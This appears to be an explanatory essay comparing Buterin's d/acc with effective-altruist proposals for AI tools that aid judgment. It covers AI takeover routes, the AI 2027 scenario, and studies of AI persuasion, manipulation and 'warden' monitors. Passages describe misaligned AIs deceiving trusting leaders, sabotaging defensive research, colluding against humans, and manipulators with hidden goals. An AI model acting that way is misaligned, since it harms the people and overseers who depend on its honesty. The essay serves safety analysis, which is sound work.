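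Neither man applied this to tools for judgment, but it plausibly explains the difference over who should get them first. Finnveden begins with AI companies and governments because they will have the strongest models and make the most dangerous decisions. Someone with Buterin's fears would expect a government that forecasts better to control people better too. Finnveden sees this problem, and thinks it may be essential for opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time as governments, so that they can check each other.

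Trust based on openness and trust based on a track record have different weaknesses. An algorithm can be open to everyone and still display a mistaken note. An AI forecaster could have an excellent record even if nobody understood its reasoning, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever kept the record. Finnveden suggests several tests that would help with both problems. Evaluators could measure whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with an AI. They could also check whether the AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. Groups with opposed politics could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge, which would apply the principle of bridging-based ranking to AIs.

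The two positions on the role of AI have moved closer since 2023. Buterin's info finance, like the effective-altruist case, would leave most of the forecasting to AIs, and both would still rely on people for some of the judging.

The two differ more over moral reflection. Finnveden thinks AI could help people imagine the real consequences of a moral principle, or find the factual disagreements behind a moral dispute. But an AI that many people consulted about right and wrong could become the kind of central arbiter that Buterin wants to avoid. This objection is an inference from his other views, but effective altruists would need to answer it. Letting people choose among several AI advisers would help, though many would probably choose the one that agreed with them.

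### Is d/acc only a new name?

Buterin's word "re-branding" is accurate about the principle, and people making the effective-altruist case acknowledge the similarity. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) describe their agenda as "def/acc", another name for defensive acceleration, with a narrower focus on AI and existential risk. Like Buterin, they would rather speed up good technology than slow down bad technology. One team can build a useful tool without anyone's permission, but stopping a dangerous one requires nearly everyone to hold back. Building useful tools also provokes less opposition than trying to stop dangerous ones.

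The two sides support many of the same tools, including better fact-checking, forecasting, computer security and early detection of epidemics. Buterin's privacy-protecting proofs resemble Forethought's "structured transparency", which could let an inspector confirm, without seeing a laboratory's other work, that it is not making a weapon. Both sides have also backed a defensive technology program that Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, created after Buterin's essay. 80,000 Hours advertised the program alongside the interview.

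The two camps even agree about a practical obstacle. In a discussion of the Forethought agenda, Vaintrob worries that few people would look up a pundit's track record, however good the tool, and she would rather improve the platforms people already use. Buterin takes the same approach to scam warnings.

People could also adopt a shared label without changing what they do. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, he often sees "10% change of behaviour" and 90% new descriptions of what people were already doing. An AI company could similarly relabel an ordinary chatbot as a tool for better judgment. Finnveden's tests would help expose such relabelling, whereas open code alone would not show whether users had become better informed.

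### A government decides whether to halt an AI project

Suppose a company is training a model that some of its engineers think could escape human control. The company disagrees, and the government has six weeks to decide whether to stop the project.

Effective altruists would give officials an AI forecaster they could ask how likely a serious accident is if training continues, and how rival countries would react if it stopped. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of an accident at 5%. Officials could look at the last 200 events to which it gave a 5% chance, and if about ten happened, they would have some reason to trust its forecasts. But those events would probably be elections and product launches, and this accident would be the first of its kind.

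Finnveden's remedy is to favor the kinds of argument that have worked on shorter forecasts, and to test the advisers by having a team make an AI as subtly misleading as possible. If people fall for its bad forecasts, officials should assume that a scheming AI could fool them too. The best forecaster might also belong to the company under review. That would be a good reason to create the nonpartisan agency Finnveden proposes, which would examine how the government uses AI, and to let institutions with different political loyalties check the results.

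People following d/acc would do more of the work in public. A prediction market could show how each revelation changed the odds of an outcome, which Buterin found useful while OpenAI's board was trying to remove Altman. Traders could not collect their winnings if a catastrophe killed them, so the contracts would have to cover earlier warning signs, such as a failed outside safety test. Officials could use pol.is to look for a condition that most sides would accept, perhaps that training may resume once independent testers have repeated the company's safety results. Community Notes could correct misleading public claims from either side. Other developers would keep building defenses in case the government made the wrong choice.

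Buterin would also ask what happens afterwards to the power to halt projects. He told 80,000 Hours that enforcing the kind of pause many effective altruists want would probably require something close to global government, and that factions would then fight to control it. He thinks nuclear inspections worked because governments kept them tightly limited to nuclear weapons. For AI, he suggests exempting models that run on ordinary consumer hardware. He also saw merit, as many effective altruists would, in the British government's approach of learning to evaluate models before regulating them heavily, so that it could act competently in a crisis.

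In this case, the forecaster seems more useful before the decision, because much of the evidence would be secret and six weeks leaves little time for public deliberation. The public tools would matter more afterwards, when the losing side needs a reason to accept the result. Officials would still have to decide whether a 5% risk was worth taking.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who proposed an early form of digital cash, raised a doubt about Buterin's essay that also applies to AI for epistemics. Dai worries that AI may by its nature work against defense, decentralization and democracy, and may speed up the wrong intellectual fields. Human efforts to counter this might then be too weak. The objection is a bigger problem for d/acc, because the "d" stands for defense, decentralization and democracy.

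Decentralization is the most vulnerable part of d/acc. Large organizations waste much of their effort coordinating people, which limits how big they can usefully become. Copies of one AI might cooperate with almost no effort, so a single system could profitably run a much larger part of the economy. Buterin partly agrees, as he doubts that many AIs of similar strength would stay evenly matched, since the leader could use its advantage to improve itself faster.

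Buterin's best evidence that people can resist concentration comes from Ethereum, where the community deliberately reduced the share of Prysm, the leading program for running the network, from above 70% to under 45%. This worked, but the community wanted decentralization and had far less money at stake than AI companies do. If AI does become concentrated, effective altruists could still get good advice from a few dominant AIs, as long as outsiders could test them and the owners did not abuse their position.

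Dai argues that training an AI to manipulate people is simple, because the trainer can measure whether people changed their minds. Training one to protect people from manipulation is harder, because someone must first decide which influence is legitimate. Finnveden similarly notes that persuasion is easier to measure than persuasion toward the truth. Both d/acc and effective altruists face this difficulty, since both want AI to help people resist deception.

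Dai's worry about intellectual fields is more serious for the effective altruists. An AI can learn science and engineering from clear results, but philosophy offers few, so AI may give people powerful technologies faster than the wisdom to use them. Finnveden anticipated this. He separates understanding the world from building technology, and thinks understanding needs special help because it gets weaker feedback. He puts much of his hope in "scalable oversight", methods that let people supervise work too complex to check in full, for instance by breaking an argument into parts and examining a few. That could work well for a long policy analysis with many factual claims, but it is less promising for a moral argument, where people may understand every step and still disagree about the first premise.

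## Could these tools protect people from an AI that persuades better than humans do?

In January 2025, Buterin described three ways an AI could take over the world and matched each with a defense he already favored. It could hack people's computers (cyber-defense), create a "super-plague" (bio-defense), or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other (info-defense). He also considered legal liability and an emergency cut in the world's computing power, but only as ways to buy time. He thinks laptops will probably trail supercomputers in capability by about five years.

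Persuasion may be the most important of the three routes because it can stop people from defending against the other two. People who trust an AI completely will not install air filters or secure their computers against it, and they may treat anyone who does as a criminal.

### A loyal AI for each person

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, builds a superhuman AI that it wrongly believes is safe. In the worse of two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

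Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though cancer and aging are cured in it by 2029. He makes two proposals for resisting persuasion.

Buterin wants a less uniform information ecosystem, and he thinks the internet is already fragmenting into one. If people rely on many sources, an AI can't mislead them all by taking control of one. But this helps less if the AI can talk to each person privately, and fragmentation might help an AI whose goal is to make people distrust each other.

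Buterin's other proposal is defensive AI, which runs on a person's own device, acts in that person's interest, and checks what others tell them. His example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and can check links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. He thinks such apps could become far more powerful and that scam protection is a natural first market. Someone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". Community Notes could not do this, because its notes appear under public posts, usually hours later, and most of a chatbot's attempts at persuasion would happen in private.

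Buterin admits that getting everyone to use defensive AI would be very hard on the scenario's schedule. His fallback is to equip the people who make the key decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at some companies. Many of them, he says, already consult several AIs. This position is close to that of the effective altruists who want to start with decision-makers. However, an AI would then have to deceive only a few people, whom it could study one by one.

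### The argument on LessWrong

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it in the comments. He thinks nobody would have the analyzer Buterin describes. In the scenario, OpenBrain absorbs or crushes its American competitors. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has raced just as hard, so DeepCent's AI also pursues goals its makers did not intend. American leaders would not trust a Chinese analyzer anyway, "nor should they". Kokotajlo also thinks the defense would come too late. If nobody can build a good analyzer until 2028, OpenBrain's AI may already be undermining whoever tries.

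Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that the defenses would come from AI. If all the best AIs belong to one coalition, they can fail to produce whichever defense would stop them, or produce a poor version. He doubts that hundreds of leading companies would solve this, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that an AI would run some risk of exposure if it sabotaged defenses. OpenBrain's employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for 50 more. If the experts suggested a great idea that the AI had left out, the employees would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI not to do it again.

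Kokotajlo doubted that they would draw this conclusion. He argued that experts could also list ten ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and even if OpenAI were doing none of them, people would not agree that this proved bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, who made the effective-altruist case for AI for epistemics, thought OpenAI would respond if the government and most of civil society jointly pressed it, and that a united OpenBrain would have similar power over its own AI. Kokotajlo replied "OK, fair," but said he had been imagining that OpenBrain's leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior employees were suspicious. Davidson's test is therefore useful only while the people in charge still have doubts, which a persuasive AI would try to remove.

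Finnveden had a different worry, that several misaligned AIs might collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans instead. A single defector could expose the others, and humans can make credible offers through legal institutions, while AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to believe each other's promises. Finnveden supports making such offers but doubts that people would offer enough. He also thinks people might be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would probably become good at making deals, whereas humans might not. Collusion would be especially harmful to info-defense, since an analyzer colluding with the persuader would tell its user that everything was fine.

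Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had not yet read the essay, but he asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of "AI-induced psychosis", delusions that appear to develop through conversations with chatbots. This is a strong point about incentives and speed, because the harm did not require superintelligence and companies still had no defense ready. It is weaker evidence about whether such a defense would work if someone built it.

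Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that slower AI progress would leave more time for defenses, that hostility to open-source AI can be dangerous, and that building one dominant AI is not the only path. He also thought a real takeover would be messier than the one in his scenario. He would rather make potential victims harder to hurt than hunt down every attacker, but he thinks that is often impossible, and that the world's most powerful AIs must themselves be trustworthy.

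### How far behind can the defender be?

The dispute is about how far the best AI that people can trust would lag behind the leading one. Buterin assumes that the gap is slight. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too big, and he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

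Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine because an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. This argument is stronger for plagues and drones than for persuasion, which doesn't require such infrastructure.

How much a delay matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio widens, and the worst case is a sudden leap by whoever is ahead. If capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as a follower *L* months behind. A six-month lag means a factor of two if capability doubles every six months, and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. With monthly doubling, even a three-month lag means a factor of eight. Capability is not really a single number, though,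 and an AI that is 64 times as capable at research need not be 64 times as persuasive. Experiments on persuasion give a rough idea of how much an advantage in capability matters.

### How persuasive is AI today?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 AI models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the AI's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they began by disagreeing. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

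The AIs were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use many facts and much evidence. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point, and training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6. Special training for persuasion made a small open-source model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so people may face many persuasive AIs, not only the leading company's. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

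*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that tested AI against human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. It analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than AI did. In a fundraising test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by 7.

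The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. A messaging service could therefore weaken AI persuaders by slowing and shortening their messages, though the AIs would still be about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater.

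Most of the effect fades. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. These results are reassuring about a single conversation, but less so if people talk to the same AI every day, or if the AI only needs one decision from them before the effect wears off.

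Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people, which found that AI could persuade them to sign real petitions and donate money. The AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behavior, so an AI that hardly changes an official's opinions might still get the official to approve something.

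### Can another AI undo the damage?

AI can correct false beliefs, but it is about equally good at creating them. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The sizes of these two changes were not significantly different statistically. Very large changes were more often toward the truth, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points away from the theory and 7% moving that far toward it.

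The researchers then told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them, and an AI rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is good evidence that people can recover from AI persuasion, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The correction came immediately, and the researchers knew the AI had lied and could say so. In ordinary life, a defensive AI would have to discover the lie and then persuade its user to listen. The researchers also measured belief right after the correction, so the experiment can't show whether the recovery lasts.

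*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) tested something much closer to Buterin's analyzer. In the study, 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, after talking to an AI adviser that sometimes had a hidden goal. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block anything. When the adviser had a hidden goal, it achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was a weaker model.

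The researchers also ran simulations in which another AI played the user. The manipulator succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the manipulator. The weak warden therefore reduced the success rate by almost nine-tenths as much as the equally capable one did.

This supports Buterin's hope that the defender can be somewhat less capable than the attacker. But the weak and strong models were all ordinary products of their time, and the gap between them was far smaller than the one Kokotajlo fears. The manipulators followed written instructions and were not specially trained to get past a warden. The researchers also chose the wardens, so no participant had to wonder whether the warden was colluding with the adviser.

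### From persuasion to super-persuasion

Super-persuasion means changing minds far more effectively than any human can. An AI that beats world-class debaters by about five points on a 100-point scale does not yet meet that definition. If the 2025 trend continued, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add fewer than five points. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that there is a hard limit on how far anyone can be persuaded.

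These are reasons to doubt that AI will soon be able to convince anyone of anything, but they don't rule it out. The trend is based on models that persuade mainly by offering a lot of information, and a superintelligent AI might find a better method. In the 2025 study, training alone made a 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, so a change of method can already matter more than a large increase in size.

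The conditions of the experiments also differ from those of a takeover. Participants were paid to talk to a stranger for a few minutes, whereas many people would normally ignore a chatbot that wanted to discuss politics. The leaders in *AI 2027* have relied on their AI for years and have seen mounting evidence that it is safe. Such an AI could win their trust by doing good work, without needing a brilliant argument. A defensive AI that checked each of the other AI's messages might find nothing false, since the deception would concern what the other AI planned to do later. As a commenter called elifland pointed out in the LessWrong discussion, humans' ability to tell whether an AI is trustworthy may matter more than their ability to build a trustworthy one of their own.

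### Manipulation or a good argument?

A defensive AI also has to decide which attempts at persuasion deserve a warning. Wachowiak and colleagues use a common distinction between rational persuasion, which relies on reason and sound arguments, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits people's biases. A misleading choice of true facts is harder to classify than a fake statistic.

Costello and colleagues found that an AI told to use only accurate information can still persuade people of conspiracy theories. When they gave this instruction to the ordinary version of GPT-4o, its average success at promoting the theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while it remained about as good at debunking them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the AI refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect,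 apparently by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

Suppose an AI wants a minister to approve a risky project. It says that a rival country is buying more chips, the last safety review took six weeks, and nobody has ever had an accident with this kind of system. All of this could be true, and an honest adviser who favored the project might say the same. The manipulation would lie in what the AI left out and why, but a warden that sees only the conversation can't observe the AI's motive.

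A warden that is too suspicious also does harm. In the user study, the warden lowered honest advisers' success rate by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. Such mistakes would matter more in daily life, where most advice is presumably honest. If one conversation in 100 were manipulative and the same rates held, then in 10,000 conversations the warden would prevent about 35 manipulated decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. The numbers would be equal only if about one conversation in five were manipulative. A manipulated decision will often do more harm than a spoiled one, and some of the cautious users in the study found a safer way to do the task. Still, a warden would be easier to justify for bank transfers and access to secret files than for every conversation.

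A general warning has a similar drawback. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that political persuasion fell by about half when people were told that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them, and that their overall trust in AI did not fall significantly. But most of the issues in those experiments had reasonable arguments on both sides. If a warning makes people resist good arguments as much as bad ones, it protects their existing opinions, including the mistaken ones.

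Researchers have proposed better ways to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behavior, with experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. People can then object to a dishonest tactic even when it fails, but someone still has to decide which tactics are dishonest. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares an AI's influence with the results of deliberative polls, in which people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions. If the AI moves people in the same direction as deliberation did, its influence looks more legitimate. This is a sensible standard for familiar issues, but nobody will have held such a poll on a sudden crisis.

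It is not obvious when a defensive AI has succeeded. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) points out that users may recognize manipulation and still follow the advice, or keep their own judgment without noticing the manipulation. The paper also describes a "protective honeypot", a warning system that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative AI when they should leave. Even a weak defensive AI could tell its user to end a conversation, without having to win the argument. That would help someone talking to a scammer's chatbot, but an official whose department depended on the AI could not simply stop using it.
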